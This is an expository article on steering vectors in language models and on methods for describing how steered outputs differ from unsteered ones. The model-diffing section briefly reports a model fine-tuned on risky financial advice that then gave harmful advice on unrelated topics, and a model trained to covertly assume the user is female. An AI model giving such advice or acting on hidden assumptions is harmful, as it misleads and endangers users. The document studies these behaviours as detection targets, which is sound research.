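# Describing a steering vector by comparing steered and unsteered outputs

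## Steering vectors and the need to describe them

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations while it generates text, to change what it writes. The model's weights stay the same. Researchers have used steering vectors to change the language a model answers in, how readily it refuses requests and how much it tends to flatter the user. The name dates from 2022, when Nishant Subramani and co-workers used such vectors to make GPT-2, a small early model, reproduce chosen sentences exactly. Subramani recounts the history in *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026).

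Someone can build a steering vector without knowing how it changes a model's output. One way to find out is to generate text with and without the vector and have a language model describe the difference.

### How the vector enters the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a typical small model. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms the result at each position separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vector, so the vector is a running sum. The activation at a layer is the value of that sum there. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the latest token into a probability for every possible next token,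 picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Steering exploits the running sum. In the simplest form, which Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, sets out, the experimenter picks a layer and replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, of the same length as h, and α is a number called the steering strength. Later layers add to h' without erasing it, so the change carries through to the choice of the next token. A positive α pushes the model towards whatever v stands for and a negative α pushes it away. Many researchers add v at every generated token, although Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that adding it only at the final token of the prompt often keeps much of the effect.

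A value of α is hard to interpret on its own, because activations differ in size between layers and between models. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, therefore rescale v to length one and set α to a chosen multiple of the average activation length on a comparison set of texts. Subramani's example of a vector for turning negative restaurant reviews positive shows how much the choice of α matters. At strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, the sentence "the desserts were very bland" came out unchanged, but at 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty". When its sign was reversed and the strength was large enough, the same vector turned praise for the taste into repetitions of "taste is bitter". Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, note that a larger α generally strengthens the desired effect until the text becomes incoherent.

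### Building a vector from two sets of text

The most common recipe is the difference of means. The maker collects a set P of texts that show some concept and a set N of texts that do not, runs all of them through the model, records the activation h(x) at the chosen layer for each text x, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (1/|P|) Σ h(x) over x in P − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) over x in N

Akar's vector for "answer in German" is a simple case. Akar took questions and answers from Dolly, a public dataset of instructions, and paired each German version with its English counterpart. The vector is the average activation near the end of the German answers minus the average at the same place in the English ones. Because each pair has the same content, the subtraction should largely cancel out the topics and leave mostly the difference between German and English inside the model.

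Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a mathematical reason for the recipe's popularity. Suppose each negative activation h⁻ has a positive partner h⁺, and we want a single vector v such that adding it to every h⁻ brings each one as close as possible to its partner on average. Minimising the mean squared distance E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖² over v gives v = E[h⁺ − h⁻], which is the difference of means. In Im and Li's multiple-choice tests on seven behaviours, this vector also scored higher than vectors from three other constructions. However, the theorem is about distances between activations and guarantees nothing about the text the model writes.

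The formula also leaves some choices in the recipe unspecified. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists some of the options in use. The maker can record activations on the prompt alone, the answer alone, or the prompt with an answer, and can take the last token or average over all tokens, so two people who set out to build the German vector can easily end up with different ones.

### Why the maker may not know the effect

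Someone who makes a difference-of-means vector starts with a name for it, such as "German" or "unsafe". The name describes the texts used to make the vector and is only a guess about the text that steering with it will produce. Two sets of text usually differ in several ways, and the vector includes all of those differences. For example, Hiramatsu and colleagues found that a vector built from unsafe answers also contained components for refusing.

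The guess can even have the wrong sign. Torop and colleagues studied vectors for five concepts in three models, looking for ones that reliably distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it. Adding some of these vectors to the model consistently weakened the concept in the output. They build on earlier work that treats such vectors as hypotheses to be tested by steering the model and looking at the result.

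Vectors found by optimisation may come without even a guess about what they do. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a research post from 2024, describes a method that searches for vectors without a target behaviour. It adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and an intermediate length tends to give text that is both fluent and unlike the model's usual output. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, raised a small model's accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%. The search did not specify how the vector would do this, but reading the output shows that it makes the model write out its reasoning step by step.

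A steering vector's effect may be hard to infer from its training objective, even when the objective is clear. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model. They compared next-token probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 prompts and found that it mainly made the answer more likely to begin with "To", which the natural label "improves mathematical reasoning" would not have revealed. Appending "To" to each prompt, without the vector, recovered about 75% of the gain in accuracy.

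A steering vector can sometimes be decoded directly, without looking at the output. Sinii and colleagues could do something like this because a last-layer vector acts almost directly on the choice of word. A vector in a middle layer is harder to decode because many layers of computation follow it. Natural language autoencoders, which are models trained to translate activations into sentences, are another option. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that these sentences often contain invented claims, and that further training reduced them. These tools describe the inside of the model, so the vector's effect on the text still has to be checked in the text itself.

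### The task stated formally

Let x be a prompt and y a response made of tokens y₁, …, y_L. The model gives each token a probability that depends on everything before it, and the probability of the whole response is the product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Adding αv at every step changes each factor, which gives a new distribution over responses, p(y | x; v, α). When α is zero, this distribution is the same as p(y | x). There are too many possible responses to list, so the investigator draws samples. Steered samples are responses drawn from p(y | x; v, α), and unsteered samples are responses drawn from p(y | x). The prompt set is the set of prompts used to generate both.

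A description d is a sentence in ordinary language that is either true or false of a given response. Its score is the difference in how often it is true, averaged over the prompt set:

Δ(d) = average over x of [ P(d is true of a steered sample) − P(d is true of an unsteered sample) ]

The task is to find a sentence d for which Δ(d) is well above zero. For example, if "the answer is in German" were true of 97% of steered samples and 1% of unsteered ones, Δ(d) would be 0.96. A vector that removes something can be described by a sentence about what is absent, such as "the answer contains no apology", which steering makes true more often.

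This definition ties a description to a steering strength and a prompt set. Subramani's sentiment vector would have received no description if tested only on the dessert sentence at strength 1.0. A vector that pushes every topic towards medicine might likewise go unnoticed if the prompts were all medical questions. The definition also allows many descriptions of the same vector. "The answer is in German", "the answer is not in English" and "the answer contains the word *und*" might all score highly for Akar's vector, but a reader would prefer the first because it explains the other two.

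There is a ceiling on Δ(d). For any prompt, the set of responses that steering made more probable separates the two distributions better than any other set, and the gap it achieves is known as the total variation distance. No sentence can score higher than the average of that distance over the prompts. Nothing guarantees, however, that a short sentence in English picks out anything like this set. (For long responses the ceiling is also rather loose, because small shifts in the probability of each token accumulate until almost any two distributions are nearly separable in principle.)

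### Reasons for wanting a description

Anyone who plans to use a steering vector has a practical reason to learn its side effects. But the main motive for describing vectors is a more theoretical dispute over whether, as some people suspect, certain vectors control behaviour that nobody can put into words.

The idea that steering might elicit what a prompt cannot dates from the early days of the method. An early paper presented *activation addition*, which built a vector from just two prompts, "Love" and "Hate". It described a hypothetical model whose training text contained nothing both eloquent and mathematical. There may be no prompt that makes such a model write eloquent mathematical prose, but steering might activate both abilities together. More recently, *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) builds steering directions from a sample of an author's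 writing, explicitly as an alternative to describing the style in language.

An accurate description of a vector's effect would be evidence against the claim that the effect can't be put into words. If a judge (any language model that reads and assesses the samples) writes a sentence that holds up on new samples and accounts for most of the change, then the behaviour merely lacked a label. For example, the "To" vector of Sinii and colleagues had a seemingly deep effect that turned out to have a largely mundane description. A partial description is much weaker evidence. "Uses shorter sentences" may be true of a vector for a novelist's style but leave out everything that makes the style recognisable. Failure to find a description is weaker evidence still, since the judge may have read too few samples or missed the pattern.

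There is some reason to expect that effects which seem impossible to put into words can often be described. *DimSteer* (2026), which presents a writing tool with automatically discovered style controls, draws on older research on how people form preferences. A writer may be unable to say in advance that a message should be warmer or less deferential, yet recognise the preference at once when the option appears on the screen. A vector's effect may therefore have a name even if the vector's maker could not find one, and the maker's failure is only weak evidence to the contrary.

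A description can also be correct and still fail to reproduce the effect when someone uses it as a prompt. This is unsurprising, since Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, there is almost surely no prompt that puts the model into exactly the internal states that steering produces. The reason is that the possible prompts are countable, while the space of activations is continuous. The theorem does not rule out a prompt that produces similar text, because different internal states can lead to similar output. Akar, for example, used an automated search to find a string of tokens that reproduced the German vector's behaviour almost perfectly when appended to the prompt.

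The closest experimental evidence comes from a related method. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a model new words for seven behaviours, obtained descriptions of those words from the model's answers about them, and used the descriptions as prompts. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's default behaviour and the target, and the descriptions closed 83%. For a word that made the model overuse "like", the figures were 103% and 32%. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this description was inaccurate, so it is not a clear case of a correct description failing as a prompt. Still, success as a prompt seems best treated as extra evidence for a description, and failure as a reason to recheck the description before discarding it.

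### The procedure in outline

The investigator first chooses a prompt set and a steering strength, and the model generates steered and unsteered samples on those prompts. A second role, the proposer, is filled by a language model that reads some of the samples and drafts candidate descriptions. A verifier, which can be the same language model, then checks each candidate against samples held out from the proposer, one sample at a time.

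## Methods for describing how two sets of text differ

The split between a proposer and a verifier comes from work on comparing text collections in general, such as reviews by two groups of customers. Researchers later used it to compare the outputs of two language models. Steered and unsteered samples are also text collections, so much of this work applies to them.

### Propose, then verify

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, looked for a sentence that is true more often of texts in one collection, D₁, than of texts in another, D₀. They used the language model GPT-3 to propose candidate sentences, but its 2,048-token limit left room for only about five samples from each collection, far too few to establish a pattern. They therefore had GPT-3 propose many candidates from different small sets of samples, then used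 another model to check each candidate on more samples.

The proposer's prompt listed five samples from each collection and ended with the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", which GPT-3 completed. A typical completion was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", which contains two claims, one of them about a whole group. Zhong and colleagues wanted a single claim that someone could check against a single text, so they barred words like "group" from the completion and cut it off at the first comma or full stop.

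Five random samples can easily miss the difference between two collections, because when the collections overlap, some texts in D₁ don't show it at all. To find clearer examples, Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier, RoBERTa-Large, to predict which collection each text came from, and ranked the texts by the classifier's confidence. They drew samples from the top 5%, the top 20% and the whole collection. For each pool, they built ten prompts with different samples and took two completions per prompt, giving 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidates. Choosing the clearest samples makes a pattern easier to spot but may also make it look more common than it is, so the check has to use samples that weren't selected this way.

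For the check, let h(x₁, x₀) be 1 if people would consider the text x₁ a better fit for the description than x₀, and 0 otherwise. The score of a description is its classification accuracy:

CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)], with x₁ drawn from D₁ and x₀ drawn from D₀

This is the chance that someone who knows only the description can tell which text in a random pair came from D₁. Asking people about every pair would have cost too much, so a question-answering model called UnifiedQA stood in for them. Let V(s, x₁, x₀) be 1 if UnifiedQA answers "yes" when asked whether the description s fits the first text better than the second. The answer might depend on which text comes first, so Zhong and colleagues asked the question in both orders and combined the answers:

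ĥ(x₁, x₀) = ½ [V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1]

If the verifier gives the same answer in both orders, the pair counts as ½, which favours neither collection. They averaged ĥ over 400 random pairs for each of the 60 candidates and kept the five with the highest averages.

There is a simple link between this score and Δ(d), the difference in how often a description d is true of steered and of unsteered samples. Suppose d is true of a fraction p₁ of the texts in D₁ and p₀ of those in D₀, and that the verifier makes no mistakes. A pair scores 1 if d is true only of x₁, 0 if it is true only of x₀, and ½ otherwise, so the average is

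p₁(1 − p₀) + ½ [p₁p₀ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₀)] = ½ + ½ (p₁ − p₀)

If D₁ is the set of steered samples and D₀ is the set of unsteered samples, then p₁ − p₀ is Δ(d). A description with Δ(d) = 0.96 therefore has a classification accuracy of 0.98, and one that is equally true of both sets has an accuracy of 0.5.

Neither GPT-3 nor UnifiedQA had been trained for this task, so Zhong and colleagues compiled 302 descriptions, had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one, paid crowdworkers to remove texts that didn't fit, and trained both models on the resulting data. They then tested the method on 54 classification datasets that came with human descriptions of the positive class. They counted a success when at least one of the top five descriptions had the same or nearly the same meaning as a human one.

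| Proposer | Training for the proposer | Re-ranking by the verifier | Success on 54 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | no | no | 7% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | no | yes | 31% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | yes | yes | 61% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | yes | yes | 76% |

These numbers are out of date, since a current model can read hundreds of responses in one prompt and compare them without special training. But the increase from 7% to 31% came from checking alone, with the same untrained proposer. Checking is still necessary because a model that reads some samples and drafts a description has not counted how many samples fit it.

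In one case the method's description was more accurate than the human one. Several research groups had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The method described the "objective" sentences as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" ones as quotes from film reviews. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that the sentences did come from those sources. The name given to a steering vector can be inaccurate in the same way.

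### A stated goal and a test for chance

A year later, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) revised the task and named it D5 in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. The user supplies a goal along with the two collections, such as "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B". The goal matters because the description that best separates two collections may be useless. For example, if a teacher wants to know how the style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones, the description "achieves higher scores" separates the essays perfectly but doesn't describe their style.

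D5 also replaced the comparison of pairs with a judgement about one text at a time. Let T(h, x) be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that the description h is true of the text x. Zhong and colleagues obtained it by averaging the answers of three crowdworkers. The validity of a description is then

V(h) = E[T(h, x)] over x in collection A − E[T(h, x)] over x in collection B

When every judgement is yes or no, V(h) is a difference in rates, like Δ(d), and so is easy to interpret. But judging texts one at a time can miss small, consistent changes. If a vector makes every answer slightly warmer, the share of answers judged "warm" might hardly change, even though a reader who saw the steered and unsteered answers side by side would notice the difference.

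A proposer can also pick up chance features of the samples it has read. Zhong and colleagues therefore split each collection into an exploration half and a validation half. The system could use only the exploration half, and the evaluators measured V(h) on samples from the validation half. The researchers then applied a one-sided t-test, which compares the measured difference with the variation between samples and gives the probability of a difference at least that large if h were no truer of A than of B. The system itself used a language model, Flan-T5, instead of crowdworkers, though the model's judgments did not always match theirs.

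To test whether stating a goal helps, Zhong and colleagues generated 300 pairs of text collections, each with a known difference relevant to the goal and a decoy difference that was deliberately more obvious. For example, if the goal was to find the difference in topic, collection A might consist of English texts mostly about sports and collection B of French texts mostly about art. Every text in A would be in English and every text in B in French, while the share of texts on the assigned topic varied from 60% to 100%. A system that ignored the goal would tend to report the difference in language and get no credit.

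With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system answered 27% of the problems correctly when it had both the goal and the validator (D5's name for the verifier), 15% with only the validator, 8% with only the goal and 5% with neither. Without the validator, it picked one of its candidates at random, which partly explains why the goal alone helped so little. These percentages reflect 2023 models, but the set-up resembles a common situation with steering vectors. A vector may change the length or layout of every answer and, less visibly, the advice in some of them.

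An investigator can use the goal to ask for differences in content and tell the proposer to ignore length and layout. With a narrow goal, however, the proposer may miss unexpected differences of other kinds. For a vector with an unknown effect, it seems sensible to run the proposer first without a goal, then again with goals that exclude whatever it found.

Zhong and colleagues also collected 675 real problems. On a sample of 100, they rated 79% of the candidates drafted with a goal as fully relevant, against 52% of those drafted without one. The differences the system found were often small. For example, reviews of a low-price subsidiary of Air Canada mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline, a difference with a validity of 0.16. The system also tended to repeat a finding in other words, such as "rude and unprofessional" staff and staff "being rude and unhelpful",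 and neither validity nor relevance penalises this.

### When a difference is an effect

One of the real problems compared happy moments written about by women and men. The women's texts mentioned children or family more often. Zhong and colleagues warn against concluding that family matters more to women's relationships, because women might mention people of all kinds more often. A description can be valid, meaning that V(h) is above zero, without showing what produced the difference.

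Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, describe a similar problem from research on American politics. Language about national parks helps to predict a politician's party, though parks are not an especially partisan topic, because public land and the parties' politicians are both unevenly distributed across the states. Someone who chose descriptions only for how well they separate the parties would report talk of parks as a party difference.

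Steering mostly avoids this problem, because the investigator creates the difference. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) sets out the reasoning for randomised trials in which the outcome is text. Let Y(1) be the text a participant would write after the treatment, Y(0) the text the same participant would write without it, and W a record of who received the treatment. Without randomisation, the people with W = 1 may differ from the rest in ways that would make their texts differ even if the treatment did nothing. If chance alone decides W, then W is independent of Y(1) and Y(0). The treated group's texts then have the same distribution as Y(1), and the control group's texts have the same distribution as Y(0), so any difference between the two distributions is an effect of the treatment.

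A steering experiment can run the same prompt through the model with and without the vector, whereas a patient in a clinical trial either takes the drug or doesn't. Both sets of outputs then come from the same mix of topics, languages and users, so differences between prompts can't be mistaken for effects of the vector. The vector has to be the only change, because a shorter length limit or a different system prompt in the steered run would mix its effects with the vector's. Random sampling can also produce differences, so the description still needs a statistical test.

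Matched prompts don't settle which effect a description should name. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, give the example of a hospital that introduces an AI tool for drafting clinical notes. The notes may become longer, more formal and more uniform all at once. For any scoring function g that assigns a text a number from 0 to 1, the effect of the tool on that score is

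θ(g) = E[g(Y(1)) − g(Y(0))]

Wibisono and Wang search for the function g with the largest θ(g). Finding the best description of a steering vector is the same search, except that g must be a short sentence that is true or false of a text.

The highest-scoring description in such a search may identify a real effect that is only a by-product of another. For example, a vector that makes a model warn about risks would also make its answers longer. On prompts where the verifier has trouble deciding whether a remark counts as a warning, length is still easy to judge, so "the answer is long" could score higher. Both descriptions would be true of the vector's effects, but prompting the model to "write long answers" would produce something quite different from steering it. This is a reason to keep several high-scoring descriptions and consider whether one of them accounts for the others.

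Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. A vector might shorten technical explanations and lengthen replies to greetings, leaving the average length unchanged. Xu and colleagues built an artificial case of this from summaries of bills in the US Congress. They put bills from before 2011 on five topics into collection A and those on five other topics into collection B, then swapped the assignment for later bills. Every topic clearly separated the collections within each period but not overall. Of the methods they compared, only one that allowed the difference to vary by period could recover it.

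For steering vectors, the equivalent is to compare samples within groups of similar prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model's responses before and after an intervention this way. A language model typically reads 20 pairs of responses from one group and drafts a description for that group. The description must then pass a significance test on held-out prompts, with a limit on the expected share of false discoveries.

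### Comparing two answers to the same prompt

Matched prompts also let a judge compare two answers to the same question side by side. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses such comparisons to describe how one language model's style differs from another's. It defines a "vibe" as an axis with a description of each end, such as tone, from formal to friendly. For a prompt p and answers o_A and o_B from models A and B, a judge gives a score ν(p, o_A, o_B) of 1 if model A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if there is no difference or the axis doesn't apply.

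Dunlap and colleagues used two relatively inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, as judges. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as 0. They dropped an axis if the judges agreed with each other only weakly, on the grounds that it was too vague. They also dropped it if its separability score was below 0.05:

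sep(ν) = (1/|D|) Σ ν(p, o_A, o_B) over all prompts and answers in the dataset D

GPT-4o proposed the axes after reading the answers in batches of five prompts. After the first round, Dunlap and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the scores which model wrote which answer. They then showed GPT-4o the pairs that the classifier had got wrong and asked for new axes. Results improved little after three to five rounds. This step could be useful for a steering vector with several effects. After describing the most obvious effect, the investigator could look for another in the pairs that the description fails to explain.

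On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, the axes distinguished Llama 3 70B from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with 80% accuracy. Llama's answers were funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. The same axes predicted which answer the user preferred with only 61% accuracy, so a description can identify a model fairly well without capturing what people care about. On mathematics problems that both models had solved, the axes distinguished GPT-4o from Llama 3 405B with 97% accuracy. One of the main differences was that Llama tended to divide its solutions into labelled steps.

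Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck with human annotators. In an earlier study, 200 annotators had read answers by humans and by GPT-3.5, and the researchers had summarized their observations in a list of ten. VibeCheck found most of them, including the model's formal tone and lack of personal anecdotes. It missed that GPT-3.5 made up facts and that it stuck to the literal question where people wandered off topic. GPT-4o, which had to notice the differences, missed these two possibly because it shared these faults. Repeated runs can also produce different axes, so when describing a steering vector this way, it would help to run the proposer more than once and see which descriptions recur.

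### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, streamlined this approach and tested it on models with known changes. "Model diffing" means searching for systematic differences between two models without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method starts from one response by each model to every prompt and has four steps:

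1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of responses and lists the differences between them.
2. An embedding model turns every listed difference into a vector of numbers, with the models' names removed, and a clustering algorithm groups the similar ones. "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" land in the same cluster.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster in one sentence that someone could test on new data.
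4. The cluster is assigned to the model that most of its differences named. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, the cluster is discarded.

The proposer in this pipeline, Gemini, reads every pair in the exploration set and only has to describe how the two texts in each pair differ. The general pattern comes from the descriptions that recur across pairs, whereas GPT-3 in 2022 had to infer it from ten texts. A description that fits only one pair should either fall outside the clusters or be left out of the summary.

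The verifier is again Gemini. It sees a prompt, the two responses in random order and a description, and answers that the first response fits better, that the second does, or that neither does. Kempf and colleagues do not tell it which model the description is supposed to fit. For a description h and the i-th of n prompts, let J(h, i) be 1 if the verifier picks the expected model, −1 if it picks the other model and 0 if it picks neither. Two numbers then summarise the result:

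frequency f(h) = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy acc(h) = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0)

Frequency, f(h), measures how often the behaviour appears, and accuracy, acc(h), measures how reliably it points to the right model when it does. A single score such as VibeCheck's separability combines the two, because the share of correct verdicts minus the share of wrong ones equals f(h) · (2 acc(h) − 1). Kempf and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always in the same model, which scores 0.1. A behaviour that appears on every prompt but points to the right model only 55% of the time also scores 0.1, though it is a much less striking finding.

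They drafted descriptions from responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured frequency and accuracy on 500 others. The first experiment compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such training can also make a model give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The method produced the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful", which had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts) and an accuracy of 100%. A verifier guessing at random would have had about a 1 in 131,000 chance of picking the correct model all 17 times, so this rare difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

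The same run also found that the fine-tuned model's responses were much shorter. That description had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%, and a direct count confirmed that the average length had dropped from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. The combined score is 0.73 for brevity and 0.034 for harmful advice, so an investigator who kept only the top description would have concluded that the training had made the model terse and missed the harmful advice. The same caution applies to steering vectors, because Δ(d) is higher for more frequent changes, and the most important change may appear on only a few prompts.

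Kempf and colleagues tried to account for this by having three language models rate, from 1 to 5, how interesting each description would be if true. The description about harmful advice scored 2.67 and the one about shorter responses scored 1.67. The order is right, but the gap is surprisingly small, so a person should probably read the whole list.

### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

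A proposer has to both notice a difference and put it into words. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead start from a fixed list of tens of thousands of features and count how often each one occurs in each collection.

The list comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a language model's activations in terms of a larger number of features. Given an activation x at one token, it computes

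a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

where the matrices W and the vectors b are learned and σ is a simple non-linear function. The vector a has many more entries than x. Training rewards the network for making x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of a at zero, so it has to rebuild each activation from a small number of features. Many of the features turn out to be recognisable. One might be active only on tokens that have to do with dogs, for example. To label a feature, Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten passages where it is active and ten where it isn't, and ask what sets them apart.

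The activations can come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. Jiang and colleagues feed every document to a "reader", Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,500 labelled features are active on at least one token. They subtract each feature's frequency in one collection from its frequency in the other and take up to 200 features with the largest differences. They then write new labels for these features and have a language model condense the labels into at most ten descriptions, which a judge checks against the documents. For a steering vector, the investigator would pass both the steered and the unsteered samples through the same unsteered reader.

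Using a sparse autoencoder reverses the usual order, in which a proposer reads some text and thinks of a description, and a verifier then counts how often it applies. The autoencoder method counts features in every document first and describes the differences in words only at the end. Jiang and colleagues found it 2 to 8 times cheaper than methods that used only language models, mostly because the reader model processes each document just once, regardless of the number of comparisons. It also found larger differences than those methods when the researchers compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models. For example, Grok-4 asked about ambiguities in the prompt noticeably more often than the others.

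The sparse autoencoder's advantage shrinks when there are only two sets of text. In a comparison of two small models, the sparse autoencoder method used about 0.7 million tokens, and the language-model methods used 1.3 and 1.7 million. Jiang and colleagues also measured how many responses had at least one description that fitted only the target model. On this measure, the sparse autoencoder did about as well as the language models or slightly worse. Describing a steering vector normally means comparing two sets, so this result is the more relevant one. Comparing one vector at many strengths, or many vectors with one another, is closer to the situation where the sparse autoencoder did best.

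Kempf and colleagues ran an adapted version of this method alongside their own. The two had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but their descriptions were at different levels of abstraction. When they compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method produced the description that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The sparse autoencoder method identified more use of the pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text. A direct search confirmed that both methods had found the same real change, with the share of responses containing tables rising from 0.7% to 13.9%. A reader would surely prefer the description that mentions tables.

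In other cases the sparse autoencoder's more detailed descriptions were useful. It explicitly identified the newer release's heavier use of mathematical notation, which the language-model method only implied. For the Qwen model trained on risky advice, it described the harmful behaviour more broadly, as counter-intuitive or dangerous advice "presented as a simplified or overly confident solution". This description had an accuracy of 96.5% and applied to 17.2% of prompts, five times as many as the plainer wording. But the autoencoder also produced a description that linked harmful suggestions to connecting words such as "as" and "or", and it missed that Qwen's responses had become much shorter. Its features record whether a concept appears anywhere in a response, so they are poorly suited to measuring length.

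The fixed list is also a limitation, because a sparse autoencoder can detect only the features it learned, which depend on its training data. A proposer can describe anything it can put into words, including patterns that run through a whole response. Because each method can miss differences that the other finds, an investigator who can run both may want to combine their candidates and test them all with the same verifier.

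Another approach compares next-token probabilities instead of whole responses. Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens where two models' probabilities differed most, then had each model continue the text from there. They found mainly trivial differences, such as whether a formula began with one dollar sign or two. Sinii and colleagues had found the "To" vector by comparing probabilities in much the same way, so the approach may work best when a vector acts through one particular word.

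### A change that both methods missed

In another experiment, Kempf and colleagues compared Gemma 2 9B, also a small open model, with a copy fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither the language-model method nor the sparse autoencoder found the assumption. Both reported that the fine-tuned model's responses were shorter and sometimes repetitive, which was true but a side effect of the training.

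Kempf and colleagues then tried to find out why. The training had worked, since the model did assume the user was female on questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?". But when a language model rated all 1,000 WildChat prompts for how likely they were to bring out this assumption, only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Kempf and colleagues generated 200 responses from each model to each of these 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of the responses from each model assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models.

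A larger search gave the same result. They selected 513 with the highest rating from almost 20,000 WildChat prompts, and the original model still assumed a female user about as often as the fine-tuned one. The assumption was inconsistent even on prompts that produced it. When asked for an article on staying safe in Morocco, the fine-tuned model addressed the reader as a woman in 30% of its responses. The judge was also inconsistent, counting one response with the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female user and another with the same phrase as neutral.

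The prompts were therefore the main cause of the failure. No proposer could have described a difference that was absent from the responses it was given, and sampling more responses to the same prompts would not have helped much. Kempf and colleagues suggest that prompts written to bring out assumptions about gender might still reveal this difference. That is reasonable for an investigator who already suspects such a difference, but someone studying an unfamiliar steering vector needs prompts that cover many situations, including ones that chatbot users rarely bring up.

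## Generating steered and unsteered samples and drafting a description

A badly chosen prompt set or steering strength can hide a steering vector's effect. For example, the WildChat prompts hid the Gemma model's assumption that the user was a woman. An investigator has to settle both the prompts and the strength before a judge reads any samples.

### Choosing the prompts

Steered and unsteered samples should use the same prompts and settings, so that a consistent difference between them is an effect of the vector. The settings include temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Even with the same settings, two unsteered answers to one prompt usually differ in wording and often in content, so a difference within a single pair may have nothing to do with the vector.

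The prompt set also needs variety, because the effect of a vector can depend heavily on the prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this one prompt at a time. They built vectors from 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, in which one answer showed a certain behaviour and the other did not. For each question they computed

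m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

where y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y₋ is the other answer, and a logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. If the line slopes upwards, the vector promotes the behaviour on that question. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of them were negative, so the vector discouraged the behaviour it was meant to promote.

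Part of this variation came from a trivial feature of the questions, which labelled their answers "A" and "B". The models were often easier to steer towards the intended answer when it had one particular letter, even though the training questions had used both letters equally often.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) later reported similar tests on 36 of these behaviours with Llama 2 7B, an older open model. Steering moved the answer in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. The vectors were more reliable when the differences h⁺ − h⁻ that went into the average pointed in similar directions. Anyone making a difference-of-means vector can check this before generating any text.

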